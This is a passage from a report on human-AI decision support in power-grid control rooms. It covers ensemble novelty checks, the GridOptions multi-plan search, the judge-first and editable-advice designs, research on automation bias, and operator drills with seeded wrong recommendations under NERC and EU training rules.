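A separate novelty check can at least show when the percentage no longer has a sound basis. Zhang trained several copies of a network to control a simulated local grid of 907 nodes and measured how much their predictions differed. Copies tend to disagree more when a situation is unlike their training data. Standard scores of how far a situation lies from the training data detected unusual episodes almost as well as this disagreement did, but they barely predicted which of those episodes would go badly. Their correlations with the extra cost of grid violations were between 0.04 and 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the disagreement between copies. An unusual state can be harmless, so an alarm for every one would add to the false warnings.

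When the copies disagreed too much, a conventional optimiser took over. At a strict setting, it took over in 75.8 per cent of the test episodes, which removed 94 per cent of the extra violation cost in the critical cases. At a looser setting, the figures were 61.5 and 88 per cent. If an operator's tool abstained that often, the operator would need another tool or enough practice to plan without one.

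Other checks look at different parts of the problem:

- *The layout.* *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) compares each new grid layout with those the model has learned, to decide whether it needs new data and retraining.
- *The physics.* At every node of a grid, the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) measures how far a network's predictions break this rule, including on a 500-node grid that was absent from its training. The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.
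- *The inputs.* Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, corrected noisy demand data before their controller used them. In their simplified simulation, this helped most when the data were noisier than those in training.

None of these checks is sure to catch Meadow's old reading. An output of 30 megawatts is ordinary, the grid layout is familiar, the copies would probably agree, and the calculated flows would balance. The timestamp and the meter on line 1 are better evidence. If the plan's margin depends on a reading that is two hours old, the display should replace "85 per cent" with "no estimate" and name the reading.

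## Offering several options and letting the operator judge first

Reasons and confidence figures add information to a recommendation, but the control-room operator still sees the software's answer first and then accepts or rejects it. A system operator can instead set up the software to present several plans without recommending one, show its answer only after the control-room operator has formed her own, or let her edit what it proposes.

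The experiments on these arrangements tested online workers, students and a few doctors. The evidence from grid operators comes from design work and observations at TenneT that did not compare the arrangements.

### One congested day, four arrangements

Take an evening when the forecast for the next day shows strong sun over a region like the Dutch one. If every coupler stays closed, one line would carry 118 per cent of its limit after the worst single fault. The software finds three plans that prevent this (the numbers are invented):

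| Plan | Where it opens couplers | Worst loading after a fault | Changes during the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | 99% | 0 |
| B | North | 96% | 2 |
| C | North and West | 88% | 4 |

A maintenance crew will be working at North, so nobody may switch there. The crew is in the maintenance log but not in the software's model.

Software that makes a single recommendation would probably propose C, which has the lowest loading. An operator who accepts C without opening the log makes a commission error. If the operator remembers the crew, they reject C and have to start again by hand.

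If the operator sees several options, the crew's work rules out B and C but leaves A, so she doesn't have to choose between a bad plan and no plan. Comparing the substations may also remind her to check who is working where.

If she *judges first*, she might write down "open a coupler at East, crew at North" before she sees any advice. C then contradicts her note, which gives her a reason to look closer.

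If she can *edit the advice*, she tells the software to leave North alone and runs the search again.

With ten minutes to check a plan, five to compare a table or rerun the search, and twenty to devise a plan by hand, the evening would look like this:

| Arrangement | Failure it should reduce | What may go wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Ignoring a tool because it is slow to use | Automation bias | 10 |
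| Several options | Automation bias and aversion | Too much to read | 15 |
| Judging first | Automation bias | Clinging to one's own plan | 30 |
| Editing | Aversion | Spoiling a good plan | 25 |

The fifteen minutes for several options assume that she checks only the plan she prefers. Checking all three would take 35.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the second arrangement *evaluative AI*. The person considers several possible decisions and the software supplies evidence for and against each, whereas other software recommends one answer and then gives reasons for it. The evidence for plan A is that it needs one open coupler and no changes during the day, and the evidence against it is that it leaves a margin of only one percentage point.

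Offering several options could reduce automation bias because the operator has no default answer to accept. It could also reduce aversion because an operator who dislikes one plan can use another from the same tool. Leyli-abadi and colleagues make both claims about TenneT's GridOptions but report no measurements of either effect.

In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills found no clear benefit from this approach in a small medical experiment. They tested 11 doctors and 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children. One version of the software recommended a diagnosis and treatment, with reasons. The other gave feedback on the options the participant wanted to consider. Each participant worked on four cases with each version, and the software gave wrong advice on one case in each set.

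Doctors and students did not differ significantly in how the version they used affected their accuracy, confidence or trust. On the cases with wrong advice, students seemed to do worse with the version that did not single out one option, while doctors did not. Each person saw only one such case per version, so this could easily be chance. If it is real, new operators may need more help than a table of options gives them, because weighing evidence takes knowledge of the grid.

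GridOptions only partly matches Miller's idea, because operators choose among plans that the software has found. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge, operators can't yet enter their own plan for comparison. The first version also considered only changes inside substations, so an operator who looks no further than its list may overlook a modest redispatch that would solve the problem. A list can still narrow an operator's thinking, though less severely than a single recommendation can.

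### How GridOptions finds plans that differ

Several plans help only if they differ in ways that matter. Ten versions of plan C, each starting at a slightly different time, would all be useless on a day when a crew is at North. Viebahn and colleagues therefore designed the search to find plans that are good and also unlike one another. It has five steps:

1. The software calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time step, both with the grid intact and after each single fault. It excludes arrangements with more than three open couplers and those in which one fault would cut off part of the grid. To save time it uses simplified equations.
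2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, and makes sure that every hour has some.
3. It links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan gets a cost that combines line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. The software draws many random sets of weights for these items and finds the cheapest few plans for each set.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few with very little switching. There are usually four or five groups, which yield 20 to 30 plans.
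5. It recalculates the chosen plans with the full simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation.

The fourth step helps most with the crew. If one group of plans depends on North, the operator can skip that group and look at another. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice to the operator partly because she may have information the software lacked when it ran. They report that fairly simple plans often lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

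With random weights, some compromise plans can never rank first, as the three plans above show. Suppose a plan's score is its loading in per cent plus *x* points for each change during the day, and the lowest score is best. Plan A scores 99, plan B scores 96 + 2*x* and plan C scores 88 + 4*x*. C ranks first when *x* is below 2.75, and A ranks first when it is above. B never ranks first, although it has a lower loading than A and fewer changes than C. It can appear only as a runner-up, which is one reason to keep several plans for each set of weights.

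A newer method from TenneT, described in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by finding every plan that no other plan beats. One plan beats another if it is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. The objectives are the worst loading after a fault, the number of open couplers, the number of changes and the hours spent away from the normal arrangement. A, B and C all stay on the list.

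With 512 possible arrangements in each of 24 hours, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences, too many to check. But operators want few changes, so Groeneveld and colleagues treat consecutive hours with the same arrangement as one block. A day with at most four changes can be divided into blocks in only 10,903 ways, and the software then looks for suitable arrangements for each block. On one heavily congested day in the Dutch grid, the search took less than three minutes, not counting the flow calculations beforehand. It found plans with little switching and no overloads. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by trial and variation, had not found these plans.

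The study did not compare the new method with GridOptions, and the method's simplified equations don't check voltage. A faster search also doesn't reduce how much the operator has to read. At ten minutes each, checking 25 plans would take more than four hours.

Nor does a varied list protect her against a wrong line status in the model, because all 25 plans would share the mistake.

### Judging before the advice appears

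In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before they follow an AI. In one version, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in a third, they had to wait for it. Some of the 199 participants saw ordinary displays with explanations or had no AI.

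Overall, the three versions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary displays. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding mental work. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, so a system operator that asked its staff which screen they preferred might discard the most effective one. Still, staff may not use a screen they dislike if using it is optional.

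People don't always dislike judging first. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, asked 122 people, mostly students, to play a hiring manager. In each of five rounds they listened to six short recordings by job applicants and chose one. Some saw a computer's ranking before they listened, some saw it after making a first choice, and the rest saw none.

Those who saw the ranking afterwards were the most satisfied with their decisions and gained the most confidence in their ability to select personnel. The ranking agreed with their first choice 84 per cent of the time, so it may have felt like praise. That could explain the contrast with the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants may have felt that the software was withholding help.

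Langer and colleagues found no significant difference in decision quality between people who saw the ranking before judging, after judging or not at all. By the fourth round nearly everyone chose one of the best applicants, which left little room for improvement. The ranking was also always right, so the experiment didn't test whether judging first protects people from wrong advice. In the first round, people took 466 seconds on average when the ranking came afterwards, 442 when it came before and 423 without one. By the last round all three groups took between 260 and 277 seconds. The differences in time between groups were not statistically significant in any round.

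Judging first would probably add more time for grid operators than it did for the participants, who had to listen to the applicants anyway to choose well. An operator who is given a finished plan doesn't have to devise one. At twenty minutes an evening, writing her own plan first would take about 120 hours of staff time a year. If the software required it on a random one evening in five, that would fall to about 24 hours. The operators would still practise planning by hand, and the system operator would learn how often they abandon a good plan for a bad recommendation.

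A shorter note might bring some of the benefit. In a minute or two, the operator could write down only the line that worries her and the substation she would use. That would have been enough to expose the conflict over North, but nobody has tested this version on grid operators.

People may instead defend what they have written, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected happened in their experiment with hotel reviews. A control room whose operators already reject too many good plans should therefore be careful about having them judge first.

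### Advice that the operator can edit

Letting operators edit the advice mainly helps to reduce aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. As in the 2015 experiments on aversion, they chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model.

In the first experiment, roughly a third of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with roughly three quarters when they could make limited changes. Participants who could edit the forecasts also performed better, because more of them used the model. In the second experiment, about as many people chose the model under a tight limit on adjustments as under a loose one, so they seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. In the third, people who could edit the forecasts were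 more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

An optimiser's plan to move megawatts between power stations suits this approach. In the Hill and Harbour example, the plan moves 40 megawatts, and each megawatt moved cuts the flow on line 1 by 0.4 megawatts. If the operator prefers to move 35, the line would carry 112 − 35 × 0.4 = 98 megawatts after the fault, which is below its limit of 100. A small edit like this does little harm, and the software can show her that moving 30 or more is enough to relieve the line.

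Even a small change to a switching plan can make it unsafe. For example, opening one coupler fewer than the plan requires may cause an overload. The operator therefore has to rerun the contingency analysis after every change, and the screen should mark the old results as invalid until she does.

It is safer to let the operator edit the conditions and leave the search to the software. She can rule out North or lock the arrangement of a substation, and the software then looks for the best plan that respects her choice. Engineers have built a prototype that works this way for congestion caused by Germany's energy transition. In one case study, a few rounds of edits greatly reduced switching and made the plan only slightly more expensive.

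Some conditions come up so often that operators shouldn't have to enter them each evening. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed arrangements, asked whether they would use them and, if not, why, and then turned the answers into rules for the search. The developers still need to separate facts about the equipment, such as a switch that doesn't work by remote control, from operators' habits.

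### What more automation gains and what it costs

The four arrangements also differ in how much of the decision the software makes. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues examined what happens as that share grows. It combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, but none on grid dispatch. Most of the experiments used students as participants.

The researchers divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that covered later stages, or did more within a stage, counted as more automated. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the software by degree of automation and by people's scores, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

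| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance on routine work but worsened it when people suddenly had to manage without the automation. The researchers found no level of automation low enough to provide the benefit without the harm.

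The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared software for analysing a situation with software that also chose the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This distinction matters for control rooms because contingency analysis is the first kind of software and a tool that recommends a single action is the second. GridOptions falls between the two because it discards most possible plans but leaves the final choice to the operator.

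The correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. One was the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, in which people whose aid had carried out the repairs got only slightly worse at working by hand. Because the correlation is based on rankings, which ignore the size of the differences between groups, even a small loss can produce a value close to −1.

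A breakdown is also a different problem from wrong advice. An operator whose screen goes blank knows she has to plan for herself, while one looking at plan C may not know that anything is wrong. The meta-analysis counted errors like the second operator's under situation awareness. Five of the eleven experiments showed a loss of awareness with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

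### From the evening before to the last few minutes

The time available partly determines how much of a decision to leave to the operator. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) started from two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast, which becomes more certain as time runs out.

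Koster and colleagues therefore propose a different way of working for each period. They describe a design but do not test whether it improves decisions.

The day before, the operator might see four forecasts that put the congestion in different places. She picks two that differ and asks for plans for each. The software then tests each plan against both forecasts. A plan that keeps the worst loading at 98 per cent under both forecasts is more useful than one that reaches 90 per cent under the first and 107 per cent under the second. She can also wait, because a better forecast will arrive before she has to act.

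This is the best time to offer several options. Editing a plan also works here, and so does having the operator judge first, at least on some evenings. A mistake in an edited plan does little harm if the operator finds it before anyone operates a switch.

During the day, the operator builds a plan in stages. If most of the good plans use the same arrangement at one substation, she fixes that arrangement and has the software deal with the remaining congestion. She may then fix the arrangement at a second substation and repeat the search to prepare for a change in the weather. The software keeps recalculating as new forecasts arrive and alerts her when the plan no longer works well enough. Each round produces another report, so the screen has to show which results are current.

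After an unexpected line failure, the operator aims for a single plan that she can carry out at once. She looks at the remedies prepared for that fault, then checks them against the latest data and a possible second failure. If none is good enough, she tells the software which region to search and sets a time limit of under five minutes.

Suppose an operator has 15 minutes before an overloaded line disconnects. Searching for plans takes five minutes, checking each plan takes three, and carrying one out takes four. She needs 12 minutes if she checks one plan, but checking three would take her to 18, past the limit. The software should therefore show one plan first and the others only if she rejects it.

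The risk of automation bias is greatest when the software gives a single recommendation, and an emergency leaves little time to catch an error. But in this design the operator has already made part of the decision by choosing where the software should search. She can also think of her own remedy during the five minutes the software takes to compute, so a rough first judgement adds no delay unless she has a more urgent task.

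An operator will have more time to check the plan if she already knows it. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, the thesis behind the design study, Koster (2025) observes that operators who react late have less time to improve their decisions and must accept worse outcomes. If an operator compared several remedies for this fault the evening before, she only has to check what has changed since then.

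## Drills with wrong, missing and contradictory advice

Operators get little chance to learn how a good tool fails by using it at work. Suppose a tool makes two recommendations a shift and one in 200 is wrong. An operator who works 200 shifts a year then meets about two wrong recommendations a year. If errors occur at random, she has a 13 per cent chance of meeting none in a given year. If there are four equally common kinds of wrong recommendation, such as a stale reading or a wrong line limit, she meets each kind about once in two years. Even then she may not recognise it, because most plans guard against faults that don't happen, and so are never tested. These figures also exclude the problems that the tool fails to report.

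In a half-day simulator session with ten recommendations, an instructor can include three *seeded errors*, which are wrong recommendations inserted to test whether the operator catches them. The operator then sees as many wrong recommendations as in 300 ordinary shifts, and learns afterwards which ones they were.

The experiments on this kind of training tested engineering students, not grid operators.

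### Students who had seen the aid miss a fault

The most informative experiment is in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which used an earlier version of the life-support simulation described above. In this version, an aid raised the alarm, diagnosed each fault and listed the steps for fixing it, but never carried them out.

Twenty-four students took part, and the researchers excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid for an hour. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half the students and caught all ten for the rest. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the researchers told them how well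 they had done, so that nobody would overlook the misses.

Students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. Students made an omission error if they didn't react to an unreported fault before a reading had completely left its target range.

| | Saw misses in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
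| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |

The students who had seen misses watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them missed the first unreported fault. But the training did not reduce commission errors. Overall, 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. The groups also did not differ in how thoroughly they checked diagnoses. On average, the students opened 60 per cent of the relevant readings.

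The wrong diagnosis came after every student had faced two faults during the test itself that the aid failed to report. Most students still accepted the diagnosis. Learning that the aid could miss a fault apparently gave them little reason to doubt its diagnosis of a fault it had detected.

Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed the first unreported fault, but only 22 per cent missed the next. They learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. Missing a fault does little harm in a laboratory, but the first overload that a grid tool fails to report could cause a blackout.

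A companion study, also with 24 participants, reversed the training. The aid reported every fault but gave some wrong diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. They did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

More thorough checking can reduce errors, though it doesn't always. In the experiment with 88 students described earlier (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 2010), those who had seen one wrong diagnosis were far less likely to accept another. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and took no measurably longer to decide.

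Commission errors were much rarer in that experiment than in the 2008 one, even among students who had never seen the aid fail. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and fixing faults by hand. The experiments also differed in other ways, but it makes sense to practise planning without the tool before practising catching its errors.

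### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to conflict with the experiments in which training helped, which Manzey also co-wrote.

The two are consistent if "prevented" means "eliminated". Every student in these experiments received a warning, and most who received only the warning still missed the first unreported fault. Students who had experienced failures did better, but some still made the same errors. System operators should therefore expect very little from a staff memo about automation bias. They should expect drills to reduce errors, but keep their other safeguards.

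Drills may also help less at work than in the laboratory. The students met the test failures within hours of the training failures, in the same simulation, and may have guessed that the researchers would try to catch them again. An operator on a quiet night shift has no such suspicion. The groups in the 2008 experiment were also very small, and the 18 per cent figure represents two students out of eleven.

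### Six situations to practise

Drills have to cover each kind of failure if practice with missed faults only makes people better at watching for missed faults, and practice with wrong diagnoses only makes them better at checking diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues draw this conclusion for an aid with two functions. A grid tool can fail in more ways, and nobody has shown how much practice with one kind of failure helps operators catch another. For example, practice with a stale solar reading may or may not help an operator spot a wrong line limit.

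In the 2008 experiment, distrust of one function didn't spread to others, so operators can learn in training to doubt one part of a tool without rejecting the rest. But Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust did spread. If it spreads in control rooms, a drill about missed overloads might also make operators reject good switching plans.

Drills also need to include good advice that looks wrong. If every strange plan in the simulator is wrong, an operator can score perfectly by rejecting them all, and she may keep doing so in the control room. The experiments did not include good advice that looked wrong, so they can't show whether the training made students too suspicious.

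A set of scenarios for a grid tool might look like this:

| Scenario | What the operator sees | What would settle it | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | A tidy plan based on an outdated line limit | The shift log | Commission error |
| Silent | An empty panel, because the tool has stopped | The time of the last calculation | Omission error |
| Stale data | A plan based on a solar reading from two hours ago | A call to the plant | Commission error |
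| Two tools disagree | One tool recommends a plan that another rejects | Finding the input on which they differ | Picking the favourite tool |
| Neighbouring control room | A safe plan, while the neighbours carry out another | A call to the neighbours | Commission error |
| Correct but surprising | An unusual switching plan that works | A full simulation | Algorithm aversion |

The silent scenario needs a second version in which the tool is running normally but has no data on a line outage. The time of the last calculation looks fine, so operators can discover the problem only from the meters or the maintenance log.

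In drills where two tools disagree, the tool that is right should vary between sessions. For example, an optimiser might put the flow on line 1 at 96 megawatts after a fault, while the contingency analysis puts it at 104, above the line's limit of 100. In one session, the contingency analysis is right because the optimiser leaves out voltage. In the next, the contingency analysis uses last week's switch positions, so the optimiser is right. An operator who has seen both versions knows to look for the cause before choosing. If time runs out, she can pick a plan that is safe under either calculation, for example by moving a little more power than the optimiser recommends.

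### Two control rooms with different advice

A plan can also go wrong because of what someone else does. Suppose two system operators share a line with a limit of 400 megawatts. If the worst fault happened now, the line would carry 310 megawatts. The northern control room's tool recommends a switching plan that would add 60, and the southern room's tool recommends a redispatch that would add 50. Neither tool's calculation includes changes made by the other room.

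| Action | Megawatts on the shared line after the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 310 |
| Northern plan only | 370 |
| Southern plan only | 360 |
| Both plans | 420 |

Both operators can check their plans carefully, find them safe and still create an overload together.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, simulates a related problem among companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Each company earns more if it chooses well, and all of them lose if generation and consumption don't match. At each step, a randomly chosen company changes its output or consumption, usually to a level that pays well but occasionally to a poor one. Companies with AI consider every possible level, while those without it consider only small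 changes from their current level.

The researchers ran the model 50 times, with 1,000 steps each, for different numbers of companies with AI. When only a few had it, the total benefit rose towards the best possible level and stayed there. When many had it, the total rose faster, but more runs later fell towards a much worse level. In the basic version of the model, no run that reached this worse level recovered.

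The instability came from the wide range of options. A company that considered every level occasionally made a very large mistake, which the next company might be unable to offset. Companies that considered only small changes steadied the system because their mistakes were small. When the researchers also restricted the companies with AI to small changes, the runs settled at a stable level, though below the best one. Other benefits of AI, such as faster decisions and better communications, did not cause comparable instability.

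This is thin evidence about control rooms. The companies in the model follow a formula, and no operators read or question advice. In its summary for general readers, RAND describes companies without AI as struggling "to make sense of" the others' moves, but the simulation doesn't model anyone interpreting those moves. The model also has no power lines that can overload. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and they published their results as a working paper without formal peer review.

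The simulation suggests how to make the neighbouring-room scenario hard. The neighbour should make a large, sudden change that the trainee cannot offset with the plants and switches she controls, so she has to phone the other room and agree on a joint plan. A second instructor can play the neighbour, who should have a reasonable plan of their own and be reluctant to drop it.

### One drill, minute by minute

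The following drill takes an hour and uses the lines from the hills to the harbour town. As before, the flow that matters is what line 1 would carry if line 2 failed. Moving one megawatt of generation from Hill power station to Harbour reduces that flow by 0.4 megawatts. The simulated clock starts at 13:30.

| Minute | What happens | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Handover. According to the shift log, a damaged joint will cut line 1's limit from 100 to 90 MW at 14:00. | Read the log |
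| 5 | The tool recommends moving 20 MW, which would lower the flow from 104 to 96 MW. | Check briefly, accept |
| 12 | The tool stops calculating. Its panel still reads "no congestion". | Notice the old calculation time |
| 15 | Demand rises and the flow reaches 106 MW. No warning appears. | Run the contingency analysis, move at least 15 MW |
| 22 | Time is up. The instructor restarts the tool. | – |
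| 24 | The tool recommends opening a coupler that operators almost always keep closed. The flow would fall from 106 to 88 MW. | Run a full simulation, accept |
| 34 | The tool recommends moving 30 MW. Its display shows the flow falling from 108 to 96 MW and a limit of 100. | Find the new limit, move at least 45 MW |
| 42 | The simulation stops and the debrief begins. | – |

The last recommendation is wrong because line 1's limit has been 90 megawatts since 14:00. The line would carry 108 megawatts after a fault, so the flow has to fall by 18 megawatts, which takes a move of 18 ÷ 0.4 = 45 megawatts. A full simulation would pass the tool's plan if it used the outdated limit, so the operator needs to check the limit in the log. The operator also has to make the 45-megawatt move, because rejecting the plan alone would leave line 1 over its limit after a fault.

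Before each problem, the instructor resets the simulated grid to the same starting point, so that an early mistake doesn't change the later tasks. The instructor answers the phone as the power stations and the repair crew, and gives only the information the operator asks for. Calls take as long as they would at work. For each recommendation, the operator enters her estimate of how likely it is to be right, then decides whether to follow it.

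The operator faces four problems: the ordinary plan, the silent tool, the unusual plan and the outdated limit. She can earn two points on each, one for looking at the evidence that settles the case and one for the result. In the two problems with good advice, she gets the second point for accepting the plan or finding one of her own that is as safe and costs at most £1,000 more. In the other two, she gets it for bringing the flow within the limit in time.

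The instructor should report the two totals separately. An operator who accepts everything unread scores 2 out of 4 on good advice and 0 out of 4 on wrong or missing advice. Another who catches both failures but rejects both good plans for expensive alternatives might score 2 and 4. Combined scores of 2 and 6 would make the second operator look three times as good, even though she also needs practice, in her case at accepting good advice.

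The debrief starts as soon as the operator makes the last decision, with the screens dark. The instructor waits until then because a pause after each problem would show the operator where the traps were. The instructor asks what limit the plan assumed, what the operator opened and what it showed. Reichenbach and colleagues used similar questions to find out which students had looked at the readings without taking them in. Of the 77 who had caught the wrong diagnosis, only four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

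Her answers determine what to practise next. If she never opened the log, she can rehearse a short, fixed sequence of checks. If she opened it but can't recall the limit, she can try writing down or saying aloud the one number each plan depends on. If she read the new limit but assumed the tool already had it, the instructor can show her where the tool gets its limits and how long an update takes to arrive.

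Then the instructor replays the drill and disconnects line 2 after each decision. If the operator accepted the last plan, she sees line 1 carrying 96 megawatts against a limit of 90. If she rejected the unusual switching plan, she sees how it would have performed next to her own. The case where the tool gave no advice also needs a replay, because an operator who missed the rising flow may not know that anything happened.

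### How many errors to seed

A drill has to contain far more errors than real work, and that can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a meter disagrees with the model for 60 per cent of wrong plans and for 5 per cent of right ones. In a drill where a third of the plans are wrong, a plan with such a disagreement is wrong with a probability of

(⅓ × 0.6) ÷ (⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.05) = 86 per cent

At work, where one plan in 200 is wrong, the same disagreement means

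(0.005 × 0.6) ÷ (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 6 per cent

An operator who learns in the simulator to reject every plan with a disagreement would be wrong about 94 per cent of the time at work. Checking such plans, however, is sensible both in the simulator and at work. In the earlier invented example, a check costs £500 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a wrong plan costs £200,000. With those figures, a check is worth about £9,600 even if the plan has only a 6 per cent chance of being wrong. Drills should therefore reward the operator for investigating a warning sign, and for rejecting the plan only if she finds a reason to.

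Some extra suspicion may still be worthwhile. Of 400 recommendations a year, two are wrong. If drills raise the share of wrong plans the operator catches from 50 to 80 per cent, she accepts 0.6 fewer of them a year, which saves £120,000. Each good plan she needlessly rejects costs £10,000, so the saving disappears if the drills also make her reject 12 more good plans a year, or about 3 per cent of them.

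No experiment described here compared different rates of seeded errors. In the training by Bahner and colleagues, the aid missed a fifth of the faults. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single wrong diagnosis was enough to change behaviour, so a session probably doesn't need many errors. One or two errors among several good recommendations seems a reasonable start, with an occasional session that has none, so that operators can't assume every session contains an error. The instructor should also tell them the tool's real error rate and explain that the drill exaggerates it. Seeded errors belong only in the simulator, since an operator might act on one on the live grid.

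### How long the lesson lasts

The experiments lasted hours, and the students in the 2008 experiment took the test straight after their training. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, participants who had seen an early failure kept checking for two hours while their trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. An operator who gets two recommendations a shift would see 20 correct ones in about ten shifts. If operators respond similarly, a drill's effect might appear to have worn off in a trust questionnaire two weeks later, even though their checking hadn't changed.

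None of this shows whether the checking lasts for months. Drills every three months would be a cautious choice. In that time an operator who works 50 shifts sees 100 recommendations, and there is a 61 per cent chance that all of them are right. Most operators would go from one drill to the next without a real error to remind them to check. A major software update is a good reason for an extra session, because the new version may fail in new ways.

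### Drilling the whole desk

A second person doesn't necessarily help, as Skitka's experiment with pairs showed, and a colleague looking at the same screen tends to miss the same thing. Two operators who each have a 50 per cent chance of catching an error will let it through 25 per cent of the time if they check independently, but 50 per cent of the time if the second trusts the first, the same as one operator working alone.

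Drills can make the second check more independent. One operator receives the recommendation, while the other sees only the meters and the shift log. The second operator states what she would do before she hears the recommendation, and they swap roles in the next problem. This takes a second person's time, so outside drills it may be practical only for plans that could do serious harm.

The instructor can also give a vital clue to only one trainee, to test whether it reaches the other. The drill could follow the example of AEP's phone call in August 2003, with a neighbouring utility reporting that a line has disconnected while the trainees' own screens show nothing unusual. The debrief then covers who took the call, whom they told and how long it took anyone to doubt the screens.

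### What the training rules require

In North America, the main training rules are in *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2), a standard from NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) records that FERC, the US energy regulator, approved it in June 2014. Companies that run the grid must list the tasks on which its reliability depends, train their operators in them, and review the list and the training every year. They must verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task, and verify this again within six months if a task is new or has changed.

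The standard requires some companies to provide emergency training with a simulator or other technology that reproduces the behaviour of the grid. This applies only to companies responsible for equipment with operating limits whose violation could lead to instability or cascading failures. The companies choose the scenarios.

None of the standard's six requirements mentions AI or machine recommendations. Whether the rule on changed tasks applies to a new tool depends on how the company describes its tasks. If the task is "relieve an overloaded line", the company can install a recommender and regard the task as unchanged. If the task is "evaluate a recommended switching plan", it has to verify that every operator can do this. Even then, the six-month limit for verification is long. An operator who works 100 shifts in that time would see 200 recommendations before the deadline, of which one,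 on average, would be wrong.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires training away from the live desk to take place in an environment that simulates the control room, with scenarios based on real and simulated conditions. Where relevant, the training must also simulate the roles of other system operators, unless they take part themselves. Operators need a certificate to work unsupervised. It lasts at most five years, though the company can extend it.

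The 2017 text does not mention AI either, but several of its provisions suit the drills described here. Training must cover the systems that operators use on the job and how to recognise exceptional situations. Each company must review its training programme at least once a year, with particular attention to new technologies. It must also train with other system operators at least once a year on problems that cross their borders, and the neighbouring-room scenario would fit well in those sessions.

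Great Britain kept the yearly review and most of the required content after leaving the EU. Its current article on training programmes, published under the heading *Operational Security*, no longer mentions joint training with neighbouring system operators. Operators must still learn to cooperate with other control rooms in real time.

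## Testing displays and drills with few operators

A system operator has to test a new display or drill on its own staff, usually with very few people, because published experiments can't show whether it works for them. *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021) reports that a grid control room typically has three to five people on each 12-hour shift. It adds that too many tools have reached control rooms without proper tests involving the people who will use them.

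TenneT did test GridOptions, its tool for finding switching plans, with everyone who used it.

### All eight users of GridOptions

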